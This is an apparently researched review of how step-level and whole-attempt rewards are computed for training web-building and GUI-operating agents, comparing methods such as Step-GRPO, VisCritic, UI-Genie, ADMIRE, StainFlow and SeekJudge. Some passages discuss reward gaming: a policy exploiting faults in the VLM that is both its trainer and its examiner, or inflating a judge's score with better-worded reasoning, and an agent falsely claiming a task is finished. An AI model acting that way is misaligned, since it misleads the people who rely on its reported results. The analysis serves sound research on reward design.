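Lu and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned each for one pass on about 700 WebGen-Agent trajectories from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The 7B model needed this preparation, since 24.3% of its test cases had previously failed because the site didn't start.

For Step-GRPO, the researchers used 500 website requests and sampled five trajectories for each, about 2,500 in total. They removed ambiguous and underspecified requests by hand. One pass with a batch size of 16 is about 31 batches if the batch size counts requests, or about 156 if it counts trajectories. They write that more training data brought no noticeable gains, but they give no figures.

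Even this short run would take more than 24 hours on 16 NVIDIA A800 GPUs (over 384 GPU-hours), which is one reason they didn't train larger models.

In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reject GUI agents for computing training rewards because they consider such agents prohibitively expensive and often unreliable. Their 7B model fills in a prepared website template in a single output. The reward combines a VLM's score for screenshots with two bonuses, one for error-free logs and one for reasoning in the required format. Output that fails the structural checks or the build receives a reward of 0. Training raised the share of sites that rendered from 30.56% to 95.89%, and the functional score from 1.59% to 29.21%.

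So a reward computed without clicking through the site can improve function, at least for a model whose sites mostly fail to render at first. Interface tests may still be necessary for models whose sites already run. After fine-tuning, the models of Lu and colleagues had almost no start-up failures, so reinforcement learning had to improve sites that already ran.

### The results

The accuracy figures come from WebGen-Agent running with each version of the 7B model on the 647 test cases:

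| Training of the 7B model | Accuracy (%) | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 38.9 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 39.3 | 3.4 |
| Outcome GRPO, best step | 42.5 | 3.5 |
| Step-GRPO, cumulative | 38.7 | 3.5 |
| Step-GRPO, screenshot score only | 40.2 | 3.5 |
| Step-GRPO, interface-test score only | 40.4 | 3.4 |
| Step-GRPO, both scores | 45.4 | 3.7 |

Each GRPO run started from the model that had been fine-tuned for one pass. Fine-tuning contributed 26.5 points of the 33-point total gain, and Step-GRPO contributed the other 6.5. A second pass of fine-tuning added only 0.4 points, so the gain from Step-GRPO doesn't seem to come merely from longer training.

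The outcome version gained 3.6 points with the same screenshots and interface tests as Step-GRPO, so this part of the improvement required the scores but not separate credit for each step. Separate credit accounts for the other 2.9 points.

For the 8B model, accuracy rose from 34.1% without training to 38.6% after fine-tuning and 43.4% after Step-GRPO. Its appearance score rose from 3.2 to 3.4 and then 3.6. Lu and colleagues report results for the alternative GRPO versions, including outcome GRPO, only for the 7B model.

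Training made small models useful in this workflow. The trained 7B model scored well above the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (32.0%) and Qwen2.5-72B (35.9%), although fine-tuning alone was enough to beat both. DeepSeek-V3, which supplied the fine-tuning examples, still scored higher, at 52.6%.

### Why both scores together might help

The screenshot score alone raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 1.3 points and the interface-test score alone raised it by 1.5, but using both raised it by 6.5.

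The worked example suggests a possible reason. With the screenshot score alone, A's second version would get an advantage of +1.07, even though the GUI agent ran into blank pages, while B's final version, in which every tested function worked, would get −0.27. With the interface-test score alone, a decent page that the agent hadn't tested would get 0, the same as a site that never started. The sum of the two scores distinguishes between a site that never started, an untested page and a page that works.

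This doesn't explain why, in the table, training on the screenshot score alone raised the appearance score by only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the combination, when it should have been good for appearance. Better function may also have made the sites look better, for example by filling empty lists with data, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

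The 2.9-point lead over outcome GRPO corresponds to about 14 more test cases that passed fully and 10 more that passed partly. Each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, roughly the size of the lead. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about three out of ten comparisons.

This is a rough calculation. The true error could be smaller because both models received the same requests, so an unusually hard request would lower both scores and have less effect on the difference. But it could also be larger, because *WebGen-Bench* tests each function that a request describes, with about six cases per site, and a single fault can make all of them fail. We can't tell which effect is larger without results for individual sites.

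Agents also produce different results when they repeat the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, settings and agent software ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. They conclude that a reported improvement of two to three points may be noise. WebGen-Bench probably adds further variation because it uses a GUI agent, instead of automated unit tests like theirs, to decide whether a function works.

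Repeating the evaluation would still leave the variation between training runs, and Lu and colleagues report repeating neither the evaluation nor the training. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the most distinctive finding disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. They also calculated that, with the variation between their own runs, a single comparison would have close to a 50% chance of showing the right sign for an improvement of the size that papers on agent training typically report. The variation may be smaller for website building, but nobody can tell without repeated runs.

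The evidence for the other comparisons is stronger. Step-GRPO raised the fine-tuned 7B model's score by 6.5 points, which is more than two standard errors by the same rough calculation. The 8B model gained 4.8 points, somewhat less than two standard errors. Since both models improved by similar amounts, it is unlikely that the training had no effect.

The cumulative version scored 6.7 points below the immediate one and was no better than the fine-tuned model it started from. That fits the problems with adding up scores that each rate the whole product. But cumulative advantages can also be much larger, especially for early steps in long trajectories, and the paper gives only one learning rate for Step-GRPO, so a cumulative version with its own tuning might have done better. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026)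 reports that GRPO's failure in a small web agent depended on the learning rate.

Results by category also look noisy. After Step-GRPO, the 7B model gained 14.0 points on requests for data-management sites and lost 2.3 on sites that mainly present content. The 8B model lost 0.7 on data management and gained 10.3 on content. The results by type of test are more consistent:

| Type of test | 7B, fine-tuned | 7B, Step-GRPO | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, Step-GRPO |
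|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 23.5 | 30.7 | 26.8 | 30.2 |
| Display of data | 48.4 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| Design | 67.6 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |

Both models improved on all three types, but more than two thirds of the available points for functions were still missing after training.

### The same model as teacher and examiner

Qwen2.5-VL-32B supplied the training rewards and also ran the functional tests on the benchmark. A model trained on its scores may learn to build sites that are easy for this VLM to interpret and operate, such as those with large, plainly labelled buttons. Some of that would help human visitors too. But the trained model might also learn to exploit faults that the VLM fails to detect, and the benchmark would then miss them too.

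The earlier experiment in which GPT-4o replaced this VLM as the source of feedback doesn't answer this question, because DeepSeek-V3 received different written advice but wasn't trained to raise the VLM's scores. Training can expose weaknesses in a judge that seldom appear in ordinary use.

All the GRPO versions learned from the same VLM's scores, so systematic errors in those scores would affect the gain over the fine-tuned model more than the comparison between Step-GRPO and outcome GRPO. The errors could still favour Step-GRPO if separate step scores made the policy better at exploiting them.

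GPT-4o, which was not used in training, graded the websites' appearance. The 7B model scored 3.4 after fine-tuning, 3.5 after outcome GRPO and 3.7 after Step-GRPO, so the visual improvement doesn't depend on the training judge's scores. The functional results have no such independent check. Rerunning the 647 functional tests with a different VLM on the websites the models have already built would provide one without new training.

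## Judging a single action from the screens around it

When an agent operates finished software, the step scores rate its actions. In the simplest set-up, a judge receives the user's goal, a screenshot and the agent's action, and decides whether the action was right. Some judges also receive a screenshot taken after the action. Both kinds need far less input than a judge that reads the whole attempt, but they may not have enough evidence to decide.

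### Proposed and executed actions

A judge can rate an action before or after the agent carries it out. A judge that rates a click beforehand has to predict what the click will do.

Rating proposals is convenient for training because the policy can propose a dozen actions for the same screen and the judge can score them all without running any of them on the device. These actions make a fair group for GRPO because they all start from the same state, whereas the website edits that Step-GRPO compares start from different codebases. Rating proposals is also safer, since the judge can mark a harmful action, such as deleting a needed file, as wrong without the agent carrying it out.

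*PRO-CUA* (2026) uses this approach for agents that operate websites. The current policy attempts tasks, and a judge then grades several candidate actions for each state the policy reached. The judge needs neither a successful attempt nor a recorded correct action, so failed attempts also supply training data. On three online web benchmarks, the method beat both imitation of successful attempts and step-level reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards.

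After the agent acts, the next screen provides evidence of the result, such as a missed click or a page that failed to load. But trying several actions from the same screen to compare them requires restoring that screen each time, which a live app may not allow.

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) and *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) train judges that rate proposed actions on phones. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes rewarding proposed actions, using fixed rules and a language-model judge. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) judges executed actions by comparing the screens before and after. *Orcust* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic checks of the interface with a score for the agent's written reasoning.

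| System | Input besides the goal | Source of the standard | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | Current screen, proposed action | Human labels | Right or wrong | Reward in PPO and GRPO, choice among candidates |
| UI-Genie | The same, plus recent screenshots and a summary of older steps | Recorded actions, altered trajectories, continuations | Right or wrong | Search for training examples, choice among candidates |
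| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | Current screen, history, the agent's reasoning and proposed action | Fixed rules, then a language-model judge | −1, −0.5 or 1 | Reward in a variant of GRPO |
| VisCritic | Screens before and after, executed action | Automatic labels from existing trajectories | Success, progress, error type | Retries while the agent works |
| Orcust | State of the interface, action, the agent's reasoning | Principles written by people and a language model | Results of the checks, score from 1 to 10 | Reward in GRPO |

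### Correct execution and useful purpose

An action can fail because it doesn't have the immediate effect the agent intended, as when a click lands beside the OK button, or because it has that effect but doesn't serve the goal. Screens are good evidence of whether an action had its intended effect, but often poor evidence of whether it served the goal.

In the five-minute autosave task, the agent can start by clicking the Tools menu in LibreOffice Writer, which lists spell-checking, word count and macros but nothing about saving. It then clicks Options, expands Load/Save and selects General, which brings up the autosave setting. The first click was right, but the evidence for it appears three steps later. The screens just before and after the click don't show whether it was right, so a judge has to rely on what it remembers about the program. It would approve the click if it remembers the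 menus correctly, but mark it down if it expects the setting to be in the File menu.

Conversely, a wrong action can look correct. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the user wants to delete the contact John Smith, but the agent has selected John Appleseed and now proposes to confirm the deletion in a dialog. If the dialog doesn't show the name, it looks the same as it would if the agent had selected the right contact. If the agent confirms, the dialog will close and a contact will disappear, as the agent intended, and only an earlier screen will show that it was the wrong one.

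| What the screens around an action can show | What they can't show by themselves |
|---|---|
| The click landed on the intended button | The button was the right one for the goal |
| The text appeared in the field | The text matches what the agent read in another app |
| A dialog closed | The program stored the setting |
| The page changed | The change will help three steps later |

Which step to blame for the lost contact is also debatable. Confirming the deletion removed the contact, but the mistake began with the selection. When the Xiaomi team's annotators correct failed attempts, they mark only the first key error, because most later errors follow from it. Penalising the confirmation still makes sense for a step reward, since the agent could have pressed Cancel.

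### Comparing the two screens

VisCritic is the most direct test of correct execution. Its vision model divides each screenshot into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, that represent its content. For patch $i$, the system subtracts the features before the action from those after it. The result, $\Delta_i$, is large where the content of the screen has changed. The system then gives more weight to the patches that changed most:

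$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\lVert \Delta_i \rVert / \beta)}{\sum_j \exp(\lVert \Delta_j \rVert / \beta)}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_i$$

A smaller learned parameter $\beta$ concentrates the weights more on the largest changes. A second component combines this information with the action and the goal to predict the probability that the action succeeded, a progress score from −1 to 1, and one of five labels: success, no effect, wrong target, page error or timeout.

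Subtracting the pixels directly is simpler than comparing features but works less well. Qian measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. For changes in meaning, such as a newly loaded page, pixel differences scored 63.8 and feature differences scored 85.6. For purely visual changes, such as a highlighted button, a judge that relied on text descriptions of the expected change scored 58.3, while VisCritic scored 84.3.

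The roughly 202,000 training examples needed no new human labels. Steps from successful attempts count as right. Qian made some wrong examples by replacing the action, replacing the second screenshot, or pairing nearly identical screens. Others are steps from failed attempts, taken after the attempt seems to diverge from a successful one. Only these steps teach the model much about an action's purpose, since the other three kinds teach it whether a visible change fits an action.

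The progress labels are also weak evidence of whether a step helped complete the task. In a successful attempt, they simply rise with the step number, so a step halfway through gets about 0.5 even if it was a detour.

Qian used the judge to trigger retries while an agent worked, not to train the agent. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, the retries raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL from 22.8% to 29.4%. On 34 phone tasks, the rate rose from 24.6% to 29.8%, but the lead over the best competing judge was only 1.6 points and not statistically significant. These results don't measure how well the judge's scores would work as rewards.

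The judge is known to miss small changes in text. Qian gives the example of a counter going from 3 to 4, and an autosave interval of 6 minutes instead of 5 would be just as hard to spot. Animations, advertisements and content that loads late can also mislead it.

To catch small details, the judge in *GUI-PRA* (2025) writes criteria for the current state, then uses visual tools to find and inspect the relevant parts of the screen. On two mobile benchmarks, this raised success rates by an average of 5.0 and 6.5 points over standard process reward models. In Qian's comparison, however, GUI-PRA scored 70.4 F1 on phone tasks and VisCritic scored 85.2. Qian ran GUI-PRA with a judge of seven billion parameters, whereas VisCritic has about 13 billion in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

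### Cheap checks before an expensive judge

Training on single actions doesn't require a learned judge if someone has recorded the right action. *GUI-R1* (2025) uses GRPO with rewards for the type of action, the click position and the text entered. These rules take little compute and are consistent, but they penalise valid alternatives. If the recorded demonstration opens LibreOffice's options through the Tools menu, using the keyboard shortcut for the same dialog counts as wrong.

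The Xiaomi-GUI-0 reward starts with rules and adds a language-model judge. At each step the agent writes a structured response, with an observation, a plan, a decision and notes for later steps, followed by the action. During step-level training, the policy writes 16 responses to the same screen and history, and the system scores them without executing any. It runs the checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

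| Check | Method | Reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system can parse the response | Rule | −1 |
| The action and its parameters are valid and match the reference data | Rule | −0.5 |
| The required reasoning fields are present and in order | Rule | −0.5 |
| Plan, memory and reflection fit the screen, the history and the goal | Language-model judge | −0.5 |
| The reasoning, the described action and the actual command agree | Language-model judge | −0.5 |

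A response that passes every check gets 1. The compute-heavy judge reads only well-formed responses, and good reasoning can't make up for an invalid action. The team rejected a weighted sum of separate scores because the scores are hard to put on a common scale.

Suppose a group of four responses gets rewards of 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Training discourages the two responses with −0.5 equally, even if one presses the wrong button and the other presses the right one but leaves out the memory field.

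The judge evaluates only responses that pass the earlier checks, so it can't overturn a wrong rejection. An unusual but valid action fails the second check if it doesn't match the reference data. The cascade therefore has the main weakness of rule-based rewards, although it catches bad reasoning that rules would miss.

The finished model completed 72.0% of 100 tasks on real phones with live apps and 78.9% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses emulated phones. It had gone through supervised fine-tuning, step-level training with the cascade, and reinforcement learning on whole trajectories. The main results cover only the finished model, so they don't show how much the cascade contributed.

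The team also uses step scores to collect training data, where a scoring error matters less. A stronger teacher model scores each action and takes over only after several low scores in a row. One mistaken low score for opening the Tools menu would not trigger a takeover, whereas in GRPO it would directly lower the click's probability.

### Scoring against written principles

Orcust's rewards depend on explicit principles. Some, such as the rule that a deletion needs a confirmation prompt, come from developers and interface guidelines. A language model derives others from task descriptions and successful demonstrations. Programs check whether the cursor is within bounds, whether the clicked element is visible and whether the application has crashed. A language-model judge then scores the agent's reasoning from 1 to 10 for how well it follows the principles.

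The programs can establish facts that a screenshot leaves uncertain. But a principle such as "confirm deletions" applies to any deletion, so an agent that confirms the deletion of John Appleseed follows it even if that deletion is a mistake. The judge's score depends on what the agent writes, so a policy could raise the score by describing its precautions more carefully without choosing better actions.

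Despite the step-by-step feedback, the published formula doesn't give each step its own advantage. It adds the automatic and the judged rewards over all steps of a trajectory $\tau$ and subtracts a baseline $b$ for the group:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t^{\text{env}} + r_t^{\text{critique}}\big), \qquad A(\tau) = R(\tau) - b$$

A good click and a bad one in the same trajectory therefore get the same credit, as in ordinary GRPO. If the sum uses the judge's raw scores, a longer trajectory can also earn more reward than a shorter one with better steps. For example, ten steps scored 6 add up to 60, while five steps scored 9 add up to 45. The paper also mentions negative rewards for violations, which a 1-to-10 scale doesn't include, so the implementation probably rescales the scores.

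The reward accounts for an action's purpose mainly through task templates. The template for exporting a document as a PDF lists opening the File menu, choosing the export and confirming the save dialog. The virtual machine can check each of these steps. This would also solve the Tools-menu problem if somebody has written the right path into the template.

Lu and colleagues mainly report how well their models find interface elements and predict single actions. On one set of web actions, for example, Orcust's 7B model got the whole action right in 87.8% of cases, compared with 80.3% for the 7B model from *GUI-R1*. The two models were trained on different data, and a test of single actions can't show whether the rewards help an agent finish long tasks.

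### Asking people whether the action helped

For GUI-Shepherd, human annotators judged whether each of 52,000 actions helped or hindered carrying out the user's instruction. Half of the actions came from agents working in AndroidWorld, and half from a large collection of other phone screens. Annotators could also answer "unsure", and Chen and colleagues discarded those cases. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it may also have removed many actions whose purpose isn't clear from the screen.

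GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label. Under its instructions, "sensible exploration" and correcting earlier mistakes are right, while looping or ignoring a much more direct path is wrong. Opening the Tools menu could be judged right or wrong, depending on the judge's knowledge of the program.

GPT-4o also received the history of the attempt and the correct action, which it was not allowed to mention. But the trained judge, as the paper defines it, receives only the goal, the current screen and the action. In the contact example, GPT-4o could explain that the agent had selected the wrong person earlier. The judge learns to write such explanations but may lack the information needed to check them.

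Chen and colleagues started the judge from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the phone-operating model they then trained with the judge's scores. Their main experiment used PPO, not GRPO. The reward for each step combined the judge's verdict with a check of the output format, and didn't include whether the task succeeded. PPO's advantage also includes later rewards, so an early step can get credit for good steps that follow.

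| Version of the agent | AndroidWorld success (%) | Tasks completed out of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8 | 38 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 37.0 | 43 |
| PPO with outcome reward | 37.0 | 43 |
| PPO with GUI-Shepherd's step scores | 40.5 | 47 |
| No training, judge picks from three proposed actions | 37.9 | 44 |

Training on the judge's verdicts alone worked at least as well as training on actual success, which is encouraging given how little the judge sees. But the lead over outcome rewards was only four of 116 tasks, or about 3.5 points. Each success rate has a sampling error of about 4.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Even the nine-task gain over the untrained agent is uncertain.

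Better labels seemed to help. Chen and colleagues trained judges on labels from GPT-4o with a basic prompt, GPT-4o with an improved prompt, and people. The judges were 86.3%, 89.7% and 94.9% accurate, respectively. Using them to choose among proposed actions raised the number of completed tasks from 38 to 39, 40 and 42. The order is as expected, but the differences in completed tasks are tiny.

GRPO training used recorded screens, with eight proposed actions per screen. The share of actions of the right type rose from 77.4% to 79.6%. In a separate comparison, training with a reward computed from the recorded answers raised this share from 77.5% to 79.6% in 200 steps, while training with the judge's reward reached 79.3% after 375 steps. The imperfect judge gave nearly the same result as the recorded answers but needed almost twice as much training.

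Nearly all of the improvement from choosing among proposals was available without GUI-Shepherd as the judge. In a control on these recorded screens, the untrained agent ranked three of its own proposals, and 80.8% of its choices had the right type. With GUI-Shepherd as the judge, the figure was 81.1%.

### Adding earlier screens and trying continuations

An agent that has to copy a headline from a news app into a notes app starts typing in an empty note. The screen at that point doesn't show whether the headline is correct. Xiao and colleagues use this example to explain why the judge in UI-Genie also receives the five most recent screenshots and short descriptions of older steps. In the contact example, this history would show that the agent had opened the wrong person's entry.

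Showing the judge earlier screenshots improved its F1 score substantially. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong actions, it scored 61.3 without history, 72.4 with one earlier screenshot, 77.8 with three and 79.6 with five. If F1 was calculated for right actions, as is usual, a judge that approved every action would score 66.7, which is higher than the judge without history. On tasks of more than ten steps, however, the score fell from 71.5 with three earlier screenshots to 68.7 with five.

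History doesn't solve the Tools-menu problem, because the evidence appears only after the click. UI-Genie addresses this when it labels failed attempts. It continues five times from each intermediate step and, as in *Math-Shepherd*, counts the step as right if any continuation succeeds. A click on the Tools menu can thus earn a positive label even if the original attempt later went wrong. Most of UI-Genie's 517,000 training examples, however, come from comparing actions with recorded ones and from deliberately damaging successful trajectories, for instance by cutting them short.

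But this label only means that success was still possible. Opening a wrong menu counts as right if the agent can close it and carry on. Deleting the wrong contact could also be labeled right, because a continuation might go on to delete John Smith, and a check only for his absence would report success. UI-Genie's judge also decides which exploratory attempts succeeded, so its errors can enter the labels it is later trained on.

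Xiao and colleagues used the judge to find training examples, not as a reward in GRPO. At each step, the agent proposed ten actions, and the search kept the five partial attempts with the highest total scores. Successful attempts then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate on 138 phone tasks rose from 18.1% to 38.7%. This gain combines the effects of the search, new and harder tasks, and a better judge.

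The judge helped much less when it was used only to choose among ten proposed actions. It raised the share of correct actions from 60.3% to 63.1% for a 3B model, but only from 64.9% to 65.2% for a 7B model. On tasks of more than ten steps, the 7B model's share fell from 61.1% to 58.9%.

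## Judging an action by the progress of the whole attempt

In the autosave task, the click on the Tools menu turns out to be right three steps later, when the setting appears. A judge that scores the click after the attempt has ended can take that later screen into account. It still needs a way to measure progress, and researchers have used a trained estimate, lists of milestones (intermediate states that show progress towards the goal), program code, the objects a task mentions, and the agent's own subgoals.

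### A completion fraction for every step

*ProgRM* (2025) trains a reward model to predict, at each step, what fraction of the task the agent has completed. To get training labels without human annotators, it looks for key steps that successful attempts share and derives the labels from the agent's progress through those steps. These labels should be more informative than VisCritic's, which rise with the step number even when the agent takes a detour.

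A completion fraction measures the state of the whole task rather than the effect of the last action. If an agent has finished 60% of a task and then opens an irrelevant menu, the fraction is still 0.6, so using it as the score would credit the useless click with earlier work. The change in the fraction would be 0, which describes the click better, but changes are more sensitive to errors. If two successive estimates are each off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the change between them is off by 0.2.

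### Milestones from successful attempts

A list of milestones makes it easier to see why a step got its score. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, a method that takes its milestones from successful attempts. After the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o reads the attempt and writes a short, ordered list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". When a later attempt succeeds by a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

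A task has no milestone list until the agent first succeeds at it. The agent therefore gets no milestone rewards on tasks it always fails, although dense rewards would help most on those tasks. Zheng and colleagues report that most tasks got a list quickly.

To check whether an action reaches the next milestone, a small language model converts the descriptions of both into vectors and measures how similar they are. A similarity above 0.75 counts as reaching the milestone, and the agent can only reach milestones in order.

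This check compares two pieces of text and ignores the screenshot. If the description reads "click Search" but the click missed the button, the text can still match. The comparison was right on 81.3% of 500 pairs of actions and milestones that people had labelled. GPT-4o was right on 85.4%, but took 780 seconds instead of 11. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 500 pairs, so accuracy on new pairs may be a little lower.

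The score then depends on whether the attempt succeeded. In a successful attempt, a step that hits a milestone gets its similarity as its score, and every other step gets 0. In a failed attempt that reached $k$ of $K$ milestones, every step gets $k/K$, and a step that hits a milestone gets half its similarity on top. Suppose the autosave task has four milestones and every hit has a similarity of 0.9:

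| Step | Trajectory 1 (clicks OK, succeeds) | Trajectory 2 (clicks Cancel, fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the options dialog | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Finds the right page | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Enters 5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Last click | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The correct steps score higher in the failed attempt than in the successful one. The click on Cancel, which ruined the attempt, gets 0.75, while the harmless detour in trajectory 4 would get 0. The separate reward for success has to make up for this. The rule makes more sense when all attempts fail, because it then scores an attempt that reached three milestones above one that reached none.

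### Valid routes that miss the milestones

A list of milestones usually describes one way to do a task. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026) object in *StainFlow* that an agent may reach the same goal through a search, a share menu or a history list, and that predefined milestones give too little credit for real progress in such cases. In the autosave task, the agent could open the options dialog with a keyboard shortcut. If the first milestone is "Tools menu opened", the shortcut won't match it. Because ADMIRE requires the milestones in order, entering 5 and clicking OK would earn nothing either.

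Revising the list helps when the agent changes its usual route. In a case study by Zheng and colleagues, the agent had to reach four milestones to delete a note. It mostly reached the first two with a fixed list, but kept reaching all four when the list changed during training. ADMIRE has only one list per task at a time, though, so if GPT-4o put the keyboard shortcut in the list, attempts that used the menu could lose credit.

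The benefit for the trained agents is uncertain. On AndroidWorld, agents trained with changing lists completed three more of the 116 tasks than agents trained with fixed, human-written lists at both model sizes, but this difference is well within sampling error. On a second benchmark, the larger model did slightly better with the human-written lists.

### Counters in the application's code

*GUI-Genesis* (2026) builds synthetic applications for the agent to practise in and puts progress counters into their code, so the step reward comes from the application itself rather than from a judge.

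Code can check what a screenshot doesn't show. A synthetic word processor could raise its counter when it stores an autosave interval of five minutes, which would distinguish clicking OK from clicking Cancel even though the final screens look the same. The counter would also credit every route to the setting. But a counter that rises when the agent clicks the Tools menu would have the same problem as a fixed list of milestones. An error in choosing what to count would affect every attempt in the same way.

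This approach is limited because developers can't put counters into most of the software people use. An agent trained in synthetic applications has to transfer what it learned to real software.

### Following the objects a task mentions

StainFlow tracks objects instead of steps. A VLM reads the task and lists two to ten objects that a screenshot can show, which Hao and colleagues call entities. For the autosave task, these might be the options dialog, the field for the interval and the value 5. Any route that brings these entities onto the screen earns credit. If the agent reaches unexpected screens with other relevant entities, the VLM can add them to the list during the attempt.

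Each entity has a "stain", a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the entity is clearly visible and fades after it disappears. Hao and colleagues took the idea from methods for tracing network traffic. The stain of entity $i$ at step $t$ is

$$s_{t,i} = \begin{cases} c_{t,i} & \text{if the VLM sees the entity} \\ \gamma_i \cdot s_{t-1,i} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the VLM's confidence and $\gamma$ sets how slowly the stain fades. Entities that tend to persist, such as an open app, have a $\gamma$ of 0.8, and all others have 0.5. If the VLM recognises an app with a confidence of 0.9 and then doesn't see it on the next two screens, its stain goes from 0.9 to 0.72 and 0.58. For a text field, it would go from 0.9 to 0.45 and 0.23.

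A high stain shows that the right things were on the screen, but not that the agent did anything useful with them. StainFlow therefore also identifies key steps. A step becomes a candidate if any entity's stain is at least 0.9 or has changed by more than a threshold, which Hao and colleagues set to 0. The VLM then examines the candidate's screenshot, the screenshots just before and after it, and earlier or later ones in which the same entities were prominent or changed. It accepts the step only if the screenshots show progress that no earlier key step covered, and it doesn't count the agent's own claim of success as proof.

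With a threshold of 0, the stains barely narrow down the candidates, because a fading stain changes at every step. Read literally, the published formula makes nearly every step after an entity first appears a candidate. Hao and colleagues describe the setting as a way to keep all positive changes, so their code may ignore fading. If it doesn't, the selection depends almost entirely on the VLM's check.

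The final score combines both parts:

$$\hat{r}_t = 0.4\,p_t + 0.6\,k_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the average stain, with more weight on important entities, and $k_t$ is 1 for a key step and 0 otherwise. With an average stain of 0.7, an ordinary step gets 0.28 and a key step gets 0.88.

An experiment with the stains alone shows why the key steps matter. Steps averaged 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.62 in failed ones. With key steps included, the averages were 0.78 and 0.41, so the scores separated success from failure more clearly. Agents in failed attempts often had the right objects in view.

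The timing of the scores may also cause errors. In the paper's notation, the score at step $t$ comes from the screenshot taken before the action. When the agent opens the options dialog, the interval field appears on the next screenshot, so the next action gets the credit, even if that action is a click on Cancel. The check for key steps also uses the following screen, so it may correct this error for the larger part of the score.

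### A text timeline and nine kinds of step

A judge that waits until the end has more evidence, but also more irrelevant material to read. On long tasks, UI-Genie's judge did worse with five earlier screenshots than with three. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem directly on 123 attempts in which one screenshot was enough to decide whether the task had succeeded. The judge always received that screenshot. As other screenshots from the same attempt were added, its F1 score fell from 68 to 61 and its precision (the share of approved attempts that had succeeded) fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't hurt its performance, so the drop was caused by the content of the added screenshots, not the length of the input.

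SeekJudge therefore gives the judge a text timeline and lets it ask for details. It works as follows:

1. For each step, a model compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, identifies what the agent clicked. This turns a pair of coordinates into an entry such as "clicked the Tools menu".
3. The judge reads the resulting timeline. If it needs more evidence, it selects one screenshot and asks a specific question about it, such as which value is in the interval field. It can do this for up to eight rounds.
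4. The judge assigns one of nine classes to every step and also rates the attempt as a whole.

Each class has a fixed score, which Wan and colleagues set by hand:

| Class | When it applies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | The step completes a subgoal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | The agent picks the right option where matching words isn't enough | +0.10 |
| Error correction | The step reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
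| Neutral | Any other step on the correct route | 0 |
| Off path | A detour, or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | The agent ignores a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | The agent needlessly repeats an action with a known result | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | A later step uses the wrong result, or the final result is wrong | −0.15 |
| False claim | The agent claims to have finished an incomplete task, and no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 |

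These classes suit the difficult cases from the previous section. The words "Tools menu" don't refer to saving, so clicking it can count as a correct decision, worth 0.10. Selecting John Appleseed instead of John Smith is a wrong action, because the later deletion applies to whatever is selected. In trajectory 4, opening the wrong menu would subtract 0.05 from the reward and closing it would add 0.05, so the agent gains nothing by making a mistake and undoing it.

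A step doesn't have to match a milestone on a list, but the judge's instructions are to work out the correct workflow and decide whether an ideal agent would have taken the step. A judge that considers only the menu route could mark the keyboard shortcut as off path. That would lower the agent's reward by 0.05 at one step, but the agent could still earn the milestone for changing the setting. It would lose that milestone under ADMIRE's strict order.

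Wan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They measured how well it found the steps that human annotators had marked as wrong, using large models for all the roles:

| Timeline entries | Questions about screenshots | F1 for wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Changes and click targets | Yes | 45.7 |
| Changes and click targets | No | 38.7 |
| Click targets only | No | 34.3 |
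| Changes only | No | 40.1 |

The questions helped most, adding 7.0 points. Descriptions of the changes added 4.4 points, but the click targets lowered the score by 1.4 when the judge couldn't ask questions. The test set contains only about 500 wrong steps, so that drop may be due to chance. Wan and colleagues didn't test whether the click targets help a judge that can ask questions.

These figures don't test all of the penalties, because the evaluation counts only meaningless steps, wrong actions and false claims as wrong. A detour that the agent recovers from counts as correct, although it gets a negative score in training.

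### Subgoals from the attempt itself

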